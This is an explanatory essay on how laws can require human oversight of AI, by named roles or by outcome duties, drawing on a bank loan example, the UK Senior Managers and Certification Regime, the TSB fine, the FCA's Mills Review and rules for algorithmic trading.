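# Requiring human oversight of AI by named roles or by outcome duties

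## What it means to require oversight by role or by outcome

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system or its outputs and can correct, override or stop it. Laws on lending, medicine, transport and other fields now require it, because a system's mistakes can deprive someone of a loan, a treatment or their life. Legislators can write the requirement in two basic ways. They can specify who must oversee the system, such as a trained reviewer, a licensed operator or a named executive, or they can specify a result that the firm must achieve and prove, and let the firm decide how.

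A bank might use an AI system to screen consumer loan applications. The system uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to recommend approving or refusing the loan. It sometimes recommends refusing people who would have repaid, or approving people who will not.

### One bank, three rules

A role rule is a legal rule that specifies which person or kind of person must oversee an AI system, and often how many people are needed and what training and authority they must have. For example, a law might say, "A credit officer with at least two years' lending experience, and with authority to reverse the system, must review and sign every refusal." An inspector can easily check the officers' employment records, the signatures on refusals, and the timestamps. If the timestamps show that an officer signed 400 refusals in an afternoon, she can conclude that the officer didn't read them closely,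 but otherwise she learns only that somebody signed.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive contains a milder version. According to the European Parliament's summary, a consumer has the right to obtain human intervention from the lender whenever the credit check involves automated processing. The consumer has to invoke this right, so the lender need not have a person review a refusal she doesn't contest.

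An outcome duty for the same bank might read: "The bank must refuse no more than 2% of applicants who would have repaid, and must show this every year." This duty sets a result and leaves the means to the bank, which could employ fifty reviewers or none. But the inspector now needs an error rate, which is hard to measure because applicants who are refused a loan never have the chance to repay it. The bank could estimate the rate by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally turn down and seeing how many repay, but this costs money. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) raises the same difficulty for human oversight in general, because for many decisions nobody can say what the correct, unbiased answer would have been.

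People also disagree about what counts as an error. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes a good credit decision as one that is at least profitable, lawful and unlikely to end in default, and adds that other standards, such as non-discrimination, may apply. An inspector who measures only defaults will miss a system that makes money by turning away creditworthy foreigners.

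The legislator's remaining option is to require a plan: "The bank must identify how its system could produce wrong decisions, write procedures to control those risks, train its staff in them, keep records and revise the plan yearly." A management-based rule like this one requires a firm to make, follow and document its own risk plan, but does not specify a role or a result. An inspector can catch a bank that ignores its plan by comparing the plan with the records, but will find it much harder to fault a bank that follows a poor plan.

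Both kinds of requirement predate AI. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) gives two examples from British factory law. Regulations from 1965 barred the use of a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The Factories Act 1961 required only that dangerous parts of machinery be "securely fenced", and let the factory decide which parts and how. Real regimes also mix the forms. According to Wilkinson, the safety case, a documented argument that a particular installation is safe enough to run, combines goals, prescription and self-regulation. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act, which divide oversight between a system's supplier and the firm that uses it, are also a mixture.

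### Reviewers, operators and accountable people

"Put a human in charge" can mean at least three jobs. A reviewer, such as the credit officer who signs refusals, checks individual outputs. An operator watches the system while it runs and can step in. At the bank, this might be an analyst who sees the approval rate collapse and switches the system off. An accountable person is someone senior, such as the head of consumer lending, who is responsible for the whole arrangement and may never look at an application.

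Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish reviewers from operators by their causal role. A reviewer's mandatory sign-off is a "gate" because no decision takes effect without it, while an operator's power to veto is a "switch" because decisions take effect unless someone uses it. An absent reviewer is therefore noticed quickly, because decisions pile up, whereas the system keeps running without an operator and nobody may notice for weeks. An inattentive reviewer is worse than an absent one, because decisions keep going out and every mistake carries a human signature.

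That signature may not even satisfy the law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, the European Court of Justice held that a process can fall under that article when the human decision "draws strongly" on the system's output. Züger and colleagues read the judgment to mean that a process in which a person merely accepts the recommendation is still an automated decision.

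A reviewer who works through applications one at a time also cannot see that the system refuses women more often than men. Detecting that takes aggregate data and someone whose job is to examine it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* for at least three layers of oversight: real-time checks on outputs, systemic monitoring by people who can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff who enforce legal and contractual duties. A law that requires only a reviewer covers just part of the first layer.

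The accountable person influences oversight indirectly, through budgets, staffing, approval thresholds and the decision to buy the system at all. The hope is that someone whose career is at stake will make sure the reviewers and operators can do their jobs. However, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Züger and colleagues build on, criticises organisations for placing people in automated processes to absorb liability, without enough training or explanation of their role. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, expect overseers to be more attentive if they have a duty to explain themselves, but point out that a person who must file a report after every override may leave a bad output alone for fear of having no good explanation.

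### What each kind of rule costs

Legal theorists draw a related distinction between rules, whose content the lawmaker settles in advance, and standards, whose content a court or regulator settles after the event. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges their conduct. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out at low cost what it requires.

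A rule that "an officer with two years' experience must sign every refusal" requires the legislator to decide beforehand who is qualified, whether approvals need checking too, and whether two years is the right number for both a village lender and a national one. Compliance is then easy to understand and check. "The bank must take proper care that refusals are sound" is quicker to write, but every bank then pays lawyers to guess what proper care means, and a judge decides years later. Because a precise rule is drafted once while a vague one must be interpreted over and over, precision is better where the same situation recurs thousands of times.

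Role rules and outcome duties can each be vague or precise, so the choice between them is separate from the choice between rules and standards. For example, "A suitably competent person must oversee the system" names a role but is as vague as any standard, while a 2% ceiling on wrongful refusals is a precise outcome duty. People who complain that a law on AI oversight is too vague or too rigid are often objecting to how precise it is, and changing from a role to an outcome would not help them.

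While Kaplow analyses how precise a command should be, Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, ask which stage of a firm's activity it should target. A regulator can intervene at the planning stage with management-based rules, at the acting stage with role rules, or at the output stage with outcome duties. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends on how much it costs the government to measure results and how similar the regulated firms are. Outcome duties work better when results are measurable, and prescribed actions work better when firms are similar and change slowly, because one prescription will fit most of them for years.

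Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest theoretical case for management-based rules where a regulator can neither measure results nor prescribe one set of actions for a varied industry. Their main example is food. Inspectors cannot see or smell most microbes in meat, and processing plants differ, so US rules issued in 1996 required each meat and poultry plant to find the points in its process where contamination could get in, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. AI lending looks similar because its errors are hard to observe and the systems vary from bank to bank and change with every update.

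But the argument holds only if the regulator can make firms take the public goal seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out. Otherwise, Coglianese and Lazer warn, firms will probably not implement the costly parts. Federal meat inspectors may read a plant's plan and records and take their own samples. By contrast, a Massachusetts law required firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, but did not require them to follow the plans and kept the plans from the public. An AI law modelled on the Massachusetts one would produce many documents but might not change what firms do.

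### When oversight is real

Under any of these rules, a firm can treat oversight as box-ticking, producing the required evidence of compliance without becoming more likely to catch or prevent errors. To distinguish box-ticking from effective oversight, Sterz and colleagues offer a definition of effective oversight with four conditions, all of which the overseer must meet.

Causal power means that the overseer can change the result. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks it, and so does a credit officer whose manager routinely undoes her reversals. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and identify what would reduce it. Our credit officer lacks it if she sees a score but no payslips. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. Fitting intentions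 means wanting to do the job properly. An officer whose bonus depends on how many files she closes may meet the other three conditions and still approve every file without checking it. The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough for a given setting.

Gaube and colleagues instead define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. An inspector can check much of the list of conditions in the other definition before anything goes wrong, except perhaps for intentions. The public cares about the effect on harm, but somebody has to measure it afterwards.

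Giving people the power to override an AI can fail to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, in twelve pairs. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Although everyone was free to ignore the advice, participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but left nationality bias in place.

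Participants in the experiment were paid according to how well the chosen applicant worked or how much money came back, so they had a financial reason to favour predicted performance over fairness. This limits the result, but real loan officers work under much the same incentive. In the follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override. All the groups worked under the same legal regime, so the experiment cannot rank role rules against outcome duties, but it is evidence against the idea that a competent person with a right to say no is a safeguard in itself. The European Commission, whose research centre ran the study, drew the same conclusion in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), and recommended giving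 decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### A yardstick: the share of errors stopped

The share of errors that a human check stops is the product of three quantities: the share of errors that reach a person, the chance that the person notices them, and the chance that noticing changes the result. Noticing depends mostly on the person's epistemic access, self-control and intentions, while changing the result depends mostly on their causal power.

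Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank's system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 wrong. In one arrangement, every decision goes to a reviewer, who notices 20% of the errors and corrects half of those. In the other, the bank sends reviewers only the cases most likely to be wrong, which include half the errors. With more time and better information per case, these reviewers notice 80% of the errors they are sent and correct 90% of the ones they notice.

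| | Review of everything | Targeted review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 300 |
| Reach a person | 300 | 150 |
| Noticed | 60 | 120 |
| Changed | 30 | 108 |
| Share of errors stopped | 10% | 36% |

Reviewing only selected cases stops more than three times as many errors as reviewing everything, though it looks weaker on paper. With the same reviewers, the selection would have to miss about 86% of the errors before this approach stopped as few as reviewing everything. Reviewers cannot fix the 150 errors that the selection misses, however good they are.

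There is some evidence that checking everything wears people out. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes with 82 AI-graded test answers, or under fifteen seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Four workshops cannot show how common the problem is, but a legislator who requires a person to check every refusal should expect something like this unless the law also deals with workload.

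This measure leaves out the harm reviewers do by overturning correct decisions. In the example, a reviewer who sees all 9,700 correct decisions and wrongly reverses one in a hundred creates 97 errors while preventing 30, so applicants would be better off without her review.

There are few measurements of these quantities, and no government has randomly assigned firms to a role rule or an outcome duty and counted the mistakes. The evidence comes from comparing countries or periods that also differ in many other ways. In Wilkinson's example of power presses, accidents fell dramatically after the regulations came in, and many people credited the regulations together with firm enforcement. Wilkinson doubted that anyone had done the detailed research needed to isolate the cause, and believed the same regulations would have achieved less without an active inspectorate.

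## The UK's named senior managers in banking

British banking regulators have tried broad duties and then named roles. Before the financial crisis of 2008, they mostly set principles and let each bank's board decide how to meet them. Since 2016, the law has required every bank to list the individuals responsible for each part of its business, and regulators can fine them personally. The law was not written with AI in mind, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, now uses it to govern those firms' use of AI, together with a duty on firms to deliver good outcomes for customers.

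### From principles to names

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's main financial regulator until 2013, had a thick rulebook headed by eleven short principles. These required firms, for example, to conduct their business with due skill, care and diligence and to treat customers fairly. By 2007 the FSA was promoting what it called principles-based regulation, which meant fewer detailed rules, more attention to outcomes, and more trust in senior management to decide how to achieve them. Supervisors checked that a bank had sensible committees, controls and reporting lines, but mostly left its business model to the board, which they assumed understood it better.

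The collapse of the mortgage lender Northern Rock exposed the weakness of that assumption. The bank funded long mortgages with short-term borrowing from investors, and when the investors stopped lending in the summer of 2007, it ran out of money and savers queued in the street. The FSA had planned a full assessment of the bank only every three years, and the FSA's internal auditors concluded in 2008 that its supervision had been inadequate. Thirteen months after the run, the government was putting public money into Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds and HBOS.

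It is hard to say how much the principles were to blame for this. American supervisors worked from much more detailed rules and missed the crisis too, and a regulator that looks closely only every three years would also miss breaches of a precise rule. But the principles bound the firm, and when a firm failed it was difficult to show which individuals were responsible. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, reported on this in 2013. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the commission was concerned that senior bankers had escaped accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". By the time the commission reported, the FSA had fined only one former HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, who had run its corporate lending.

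The FSA already vetted senior staff under an older scheme, the Approved Persons Regime. Critics thought it made regulators approve so many people that they lost sight of those who took the big decisions. The commission argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", and wanted a narrower and sharper scheme.

### What the regime requires

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) began with banks in March 2016, and regulators extended it to insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the FCA run it. The PRA oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees conduct.

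The top layer is the senior management functions, a numbered list of jobs such as chief executive, head of finance, chief risk officer and chief operations officer, whose responsibilities include technology. The list also includes some non-executives, such as the chairs of the board and of its audit, risk and pay committees. A regulator must approve a person before they can take up one of these jobs permanently.

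Some duties don't belong naturally to any one job, so the regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities that each firm must assign to its senior managers. These include the firm's culture, whistleblowing arrangements and approach to outsourcing. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities that records what they answer for. A management responsibilities map combines these statements so that a supervisor can see who is responsible for what and whether anything is unassigned.

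If a supplier's update causes the bank's AI system to start refusing loans to people who would have repaid, an inspector can look for the responsible managers on the bank's responsibilities map. The operations chief answers for the technology, and whoever holds the outsourcing responsibility answers for how the bank deals with the supplier. The head of consumer lending may also be on the map. According to the PRA, the person who runs a business line counts as a senior manager if the line has assets of £10 billion or more, or brings in over a fifth of the firm's revenue. The head of a smaller lending business might not qualify, and her boss would answer instead. The managers' statements of responsibilities should show how responsibility is divided between them, which is easier to write down for a branch network than for a model that one team bought, another tuned and a third uses.

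The certification layer, below the senior managers, covers people who could do serious harm to the firm or its customers, such as significant risk-takers and staff who sell to the public. The firm, rather than the regulator, must decide that they are fit for the job when it appoints them, and certify this again every year. Before hiring a senior manager or a certified person, a firm must also get a reference from every relevant employer of the past six years, so that someone with a bad record can't simply move to another firm. Basic conduct rules on integrity, care and openness with regulators apply to almost everyone in the firm, and senior managers have extra ones.

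The most important of the extra rules requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules. Under the 2013 Act that created the regime, a senior manager whose area broke the rules would have been liable unless they could prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Banks objected, and in 2016 Parliament removed this reversed burden of proof. A regulator now has to show that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. It may consider the firm's size and complexity, and how well the manager arranged and monitored anything they delegated.

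The SMCR specifies who is accountable but gives little detail about what they must do. A role rule can usually specify what the overseer must check, as with the credit officer who must sign every refusal. The SMCR requires only that the operations chief take reasonable steps, and a regulator judges afterwards, perhaps years later, whether they were reasonable.

### What the evidence shows

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2019 and 2020 by surveying firms, interviewing practitioners and advisers, questioning its own supervisors and reviewing its own data. The figures usually quoted come from the survey of firms, which went to 140 banks and insurers and received 120 replies. Of the senior managers who replied, 94% thought the regime had brought meaningful improvements in behaviour across the industry, as did 96% of the firms' governance departments.

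Those numbers are less impressive given who answered. One part of the questionnaire went to the senior manager who oversaw the regime inside the firm, and the other to the department that ran it. Their job was to make the SMCR work. They were also reporting to the regulator who would judge whether they had, and the PRA itself urges caution on this point. The senior managers also saw more improvement in the industry than in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, which only 83% thought the regime had improved.

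Better evidence comes from outside the regulator, in an annual survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, a voluntary membership body for banks. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Ordinary staff have less reason to flatter anyone, and eight points is a believable size for a real change. However, the survey expanded to a wider group of employees over those years and had no comparison group, so the SMCR may have caused all of the rise or none of it.

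The PRA's administrative records are harder to reconcile with the enthusiasm. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, whether by formal written warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 posts, and 104 about certified staff. It called the number modest and admitted that it couldn't say what the right number would be. The low number could mean that staff behaved very well or that firms dealt with breaches informally.

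The approval process was also lenient on paper. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146. Applicants withdrew 98, and the PRA had never issued a formal rejection. Some of the withdrawals were probably refusals in effect, because a firm can withdraw an application it expects the PRA to reject. The PRA could also approve someone for a limited time or on conditions, which would suit, for example, a technology chief who has never worked in a bank. It had used time limits 24 times and had never imposed conditions.

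Firms reported cutting the bonus of someone responsible after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018. But the rules on cutting bonuses are older than the SMCR, and the PRA could not find that the SMCR had added anything to them.

Supervisors were more positive, and around 70% found that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Their letters to banks increasingly asked for the name of the senior manager who would fix a given problem. Having a named manager to contact seems to me the most plausible benefit in the evaluation, because it gets supervisors an answer faster than writing to the board and doesn't depend on anyone being punished.

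Half the firms thought the regime had made the industry more averse to risk, and some attributed part of this to uncertainty about how much they were expected to document. A manager who may have to prove in five years that her steps were reasonable has good reason to keep every email and minute every challenge. Some of this record-keeping is useful, because writing down why you approved a system makes you think about it, but some only protects the writer. The evaluation does not show how much of it is useful, and the same problem will arise with AI oversight, where a log of human approvals is easy to produce.

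None of these figures measures how much risk banks took or how much misconduct they committed. Because the regime started at different times for different firms, one could compare banks after 2016 with insurers and investment firms that had not yet joined. The PRA did not make this comparison, which would be unreliable because these businesses differ in so many other respects.

### A technology failure at TSB

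Under the regime, the closest case to one about overseeing an automated system is the fine on Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, a British retail bank owned at the time by the Spanish group Sabadell. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts from its former owner's computers to a new platform. The data transferred successfully, but the platform failed immediately, disrupting branch, telephone, online and mobile banking. Services did not return to normal until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in December 2022 the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

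In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced by 30% from £116,600 because he settled. Sabis, another company in the Sabadell group, had built the platform and was to run it with the help of many subcontractors. The PRA's case was about how Abarca had supervised Sabis, and it did not need to show that he had written bad code or ignored an alarm. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB kept reassessing whether Sabis was capable of the work, or that it obtained enough assurance before the switch that Sabis was ready.

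Unlike a fine on the company, the SMCR's role rule let the regulator start from a named person whose job included overseeing the supplier. Under the older arrangements, TSB would have paid a fine and its executives could have pointed to the board's collective decision to go ahead.

The case also partly clarifies what "reasonable steps" means. A senior manager can delegate work to a supplier but must check that the supplier can do it, and keep checking as the project changes. Most banks that use AI will be in a similar position, since they buy models from outside companies that can see far more of how the models work than the banks can. A manager who relies on the supplier's word that a new version is safe would have a weak claim to have taken reasonable steps.

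The case is less convincing as a deterrent, though. The penalty came five years after the failure and was tiny beside the cost to customers. It presumably deters other technology chiefs through publicity and career damage, neither of which anyone has measured. Such cases are also rare. In the best-known earlier penalty under the regime, regulators fined Barclays' chief executive Jes Staley £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, which is personal misconduct and has little to do with overseeing a system. As of the 2020 evaluation, the PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and most of the cases it had finished concerned older rules.

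### Ending certification

In October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish the regime's middle layer, certification. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that firms would no longer have to certify the roughly 139,000 people in certification functions. Firms would still have to check that these employees are competent and suitable, but could choose how. The FCA expects the whole package to cut firms' spending on the regime by £229.9 million a year, or about 53%, which implies that they now spend about £430 million a year.

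In a 2025 consultation, the UK government listed annual recertification and the wide range of jobs covered among the regime's features that "drive cost with limited benefits". After hearing from the industry, it confirmed in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* that it would take certification out of primary legislation and leave the regulators to design something more flexible. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) set out a first round of smaller changes, most of which took effect that April.

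The proposals would also let larger firms fill some senior jobs by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings about that change. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, but approval may still have mattered, because firms may have held back weak candidates when they expected questions, and nobody counts the applications that were never made. People appointed by notification would still be bound by the senior managers' conduct rules and personally liable for failures in their area.

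Ministers and regulators are keeping the named executive with a statement of responsibilities and dropping the yearly certificate for everybody below. I think they are probably right to treat the certificate as paperwork. A firm that has employed someone for six years learns little from declaring them fit a seventh time, and the declaration doesn't improve their training, workload or authority. Like the inspector's check of the credit officer's employment record, it establishes that a qualified person holds the post.

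However, firms told the PRA the opposite in 2020. In the same survey, 86% considered the Certification Regime mostly or always effective in promoting better conduct, and only 10% thought it covered too many people. Either the benefit came early and repeating certification each year added nothing, or firms were being polite to their regulator. If they were being polite, the 94% and 96% figures are equally doubtful.

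The change would make it harder to learn from the regime. For most staff below senior manager, firms would report disciplinary cases only when they ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and would have up to 14 months to do so. The FCA acknowledges that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Conduct notifications were already rare, and they were some of the only evidence about the SMCR that wasn't opinion.

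The people who would lose their certificates also include many of those closest to the decisions. Any people who review or operate AI systems at a bank mostly work below executive level. One existing certification function covers people who approve or monitor trading algorithms. Under the new plan, the firm and the senior manager would be responsible for judging whether such people are competent, and the senior manager would have to explain her judgment afterwards. Responses are due by 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to introduce the changes in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

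### The outcome duty beside the names

Since July 2023 banks have also had an outcome duty. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It covers product design, price and value, customers' understanding, and the support they get afterwards. Firms can decide how to deliver these outcomes, but they have to monitor the results.

The FCA's Consumer Duty looks much like the FSA's old principle of treating customers fairly. The FCA calls its approach "principles-based" and "outcomes focussed", which is close to how the FSA described its own in 2007. Two differences might matter. Firms now have to collect evidence about what happens to customers, whereas the FSA's supervisors could often settle for checking that a process existed. And if a bank breaches the duty, the SMCR identifies a person whose reasonable steps the regulator can examine. Whether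 this is enough depends on the quality of supervision, as it did before 2008.

The Consumer Duty remains a vague outcome duty. It sets no maximum rate of wrongful refusals, so a bank and its supervisor could disagree about whether the same figures show good outcomes. But it gives a supervisor more grounds to question a bank than the named role alone does. Even if the operations chief has well-kept records of meetings about the loan system, the supervisor can still ask why so many refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid.

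### Named managers and AI

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI would change retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. No firm asked for senior managers' accountability to change, but firms wanted to know how to comply with it as they automate more. Mills, who helped to build the Consumer Duty and so is unlikely to be hostile to the framework, agrees that it is sound, but he also looks for where it will come under strain.

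He sorts uses of AI into levels by what is left for the human to do, and asks whether the existing rules still work at each one. The table gives his answers for the two relevant regimes, with examples from his report.

| Human's role | Example | Senior managers' rules | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: uses AI as a tool | AI summarises a customer's file for an adviser | Work | Works |
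| Collaborator: works alongside AI | Analyst and AI develop an investment case together | Work | Works |
| Consultant: AI recommends, human decides | AI recommends small-business loans, underwriters guide the unusual cases | Work, but people may need to challenge the AI effectively | Works, with questions about fair value |
| Approver: AI prepares, human authorises | AI prepares a return to the regulator, senior manager signs it | Oversight gets harder | Customers' consent and understanding get harder to prove |
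| Observer: AI acts within limits, human monitors | AI watches customers' outcomes and chooses what to do, a committee oversees results | Meaningful control is hard to prove | Outcomes are hard to prove |

In the case at the bottom of the table, a manager stays liable for behaviour she may not be able to see or predict. Models can be opaque, their performance can drift after testing, and a supplier can change them. Mills worries that a regulator may be unable to identify anyone who is responsible in practice for an AI system's decisions, or who has real control over them. The responsibilities map would still name a legally responsible manager. But if the regulator can't show what a reasonable person would have done differently, the reasonable-steps test protects that manager, and the bank again has a failure for which nobody is held responsible.

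In the last row's example, a committee oversees the results of an autonomous system. Mills doesn't remark on the irony that, in the commission's view, bankers had hidden behind this kind of arrangement. The SMCR doesn't forbid it, and a statement of responsibilities can still name the committee's chair. But the example suggests how easily collective oversight comes back when there is too much for one person to watch.

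I am less sure than Mills that everything works at the consultant level. He mostly tests whether someone can trace accountability and show evidence of it. A recorded human decision makes that possible, but it doesn't show that the human catches errors. If a bank's underwriters deferred to a biased system as readily as the professionals in the European Commission's experiment did, accountability would be clear but the loans would still be biased.

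His scale also misses how much harder AI can make the head of lending's job at the loan-screening bank. He points out that adding AI to a process that is already automatic, such as an instant loan assessment, leaves the human role unchanged, so the bank doesn't move along the scale. But the bank may have replaced a simple scorecard, whose workings she could read on one page, with a model that nobody can read.

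### Doubts about the human in the loop

A common safeguard is a "human in the loop", someone who checks or approves what the AI does. Mills accepts that a reviewer can add judgement, but thinks the safeguard weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the system too readily. He warns that saying a person remains in the loop won't be enough. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports a similar view from executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, who suggest that keeping someone accountable overall matters more.

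One can see why a bank supervisor would want a named executive to be responsible. A reviewer loses focus after a few hundred files, while one executive can be accountable for ten million decisions. The executive also controls what makes review work or fail, such as how many reviewers the bank employs and whether it punishes them for being slow. If she expects to lose her job over a bad system, she has a reason to pay for good checks.

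Accountability does not stop a wrong decision on its own, because someone or something still has to notice it. Shifting the emphasis from the reviewer to the executive helps only if the executive then sets up a better check than the reviewer, and a nervous executive might improve the paperwork instead. Half of firms reported more risk aversion in 2020, and there were complaints about documentation, so that possibility is worth taking seriously.

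Regulators can address this by telling managers which steps count. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps when AI acts with more autonomy. He would expect firms to keep testing a system once it is live, to have controls that detect when it moves outside its expected limits, and to act on what they find. These demands are more useful than requiring a signature, because a supervisor can ask for the test results. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its AI testing schemes in *AI in financial services* (2026), and it updated them on 1 December. Examples are an easy way to make a vague standard more precise without writing a rule that the next model will make obsolete.

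The most valuable step the head of consumer lending could take would be to lend to a random sample of refused applicants. This is expensive, and the SMCR does not oblige her to do it. The Consumer Duty comes closer because it requires the bank to monitor what happens to customers, but a bank could track complaints and arrears among the people it accepted for years without learning anything about those it refused.

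## Human checks on algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement, so nobody can review an order before it goes out, as a loan officer can review a file before a refusal. In May 2021 a software fault at Citigroup's London-based trading firm produced about 600 orders a second for a single company's shares. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the program had generated more than a million orders by the time the bank's technicians stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem, but the bank's own monitoring staff missed it because the same fault had disabled the control that would have alerted them.

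Regulators have been writing rules for algorithmic trading since about 2010, long before they turned to AI. Since no person can check each order, they rely heavily on technical rules that specify what the trading systems themselves must do.

### The American market access rule

In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange, for themselves or for clients. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take the firm or a client over a pre-set credit or capital limit, has an inappropriate price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a client can't substitute its own.

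The SEC requires brokers to set "appropriate" numerical limits but lets them choose the figures. It also imposes a management-based duty to document the controls and review them at least once a year, and a role-based rule that the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. This makes the chief executive an accountable person, like the named managers under the UK's SMCR.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes that certificate as based on firms' own tests of their controls. It also lists a rule based more purely on role, which requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register.

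### The European rules

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires two parties to monitor each algorithm in real time while a firm is trading: the trader in charge of it and a risk function that does not report to that trader. The monitoring system must generate its alerts within five seconds. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU.

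The regulation also requires risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge traders. These requirements are close to the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. If a firm's own limits block an order, the firm may send it only in exceptional cases, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

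| Requirement | US rule | EU and UK rules | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits on orders | Yes, at levels the broker sets | Yes, at levels the firm sets | Technical |
| Kill function | Not specified | Yes | Technical, but an operator has to use it |
| Live monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | Trader and separate risk function, alerts in five seconds | Role (operators), with a technical rule for alerts |
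| Approval of a new algorithm | Not specified | A person designated by senior management | Role (reviewer) |
| Yearly review | Broker reviews, chief executive certifies | Risk function reports, internal audit checks, senior management approves | Management-based, with an accountable role |
| No unintended behaviour or disorderly trading | Not specified | Testing methods must ensure it | Outcome |

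The outcome duty in the last row has no numerical threshold, and a firm mostly learns that it has breached the duty when something goes wrong in public.

These rules changed little in 2025 and 2026. The FCA handbook's version of the RTS 6 chapter that contains the controls has one amendment from 2025, which replaces references to EU law with British ones in the article on yearly self-assessment and leaves the duties unchanged. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing for national supervisors, whose practices had diverged on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing. The law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that the briefing is not binding and that RTS 6 never mentions AI, but that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the yearly self-assessment. According to JD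 Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading still counts as algorithmic, and so stays under the rules, when a person intervenes but an algorithm sets any parameter of the order other than where to send it.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones to send to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code on the router's servers a few days before Knight's trading disaster but missed one of the eight. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

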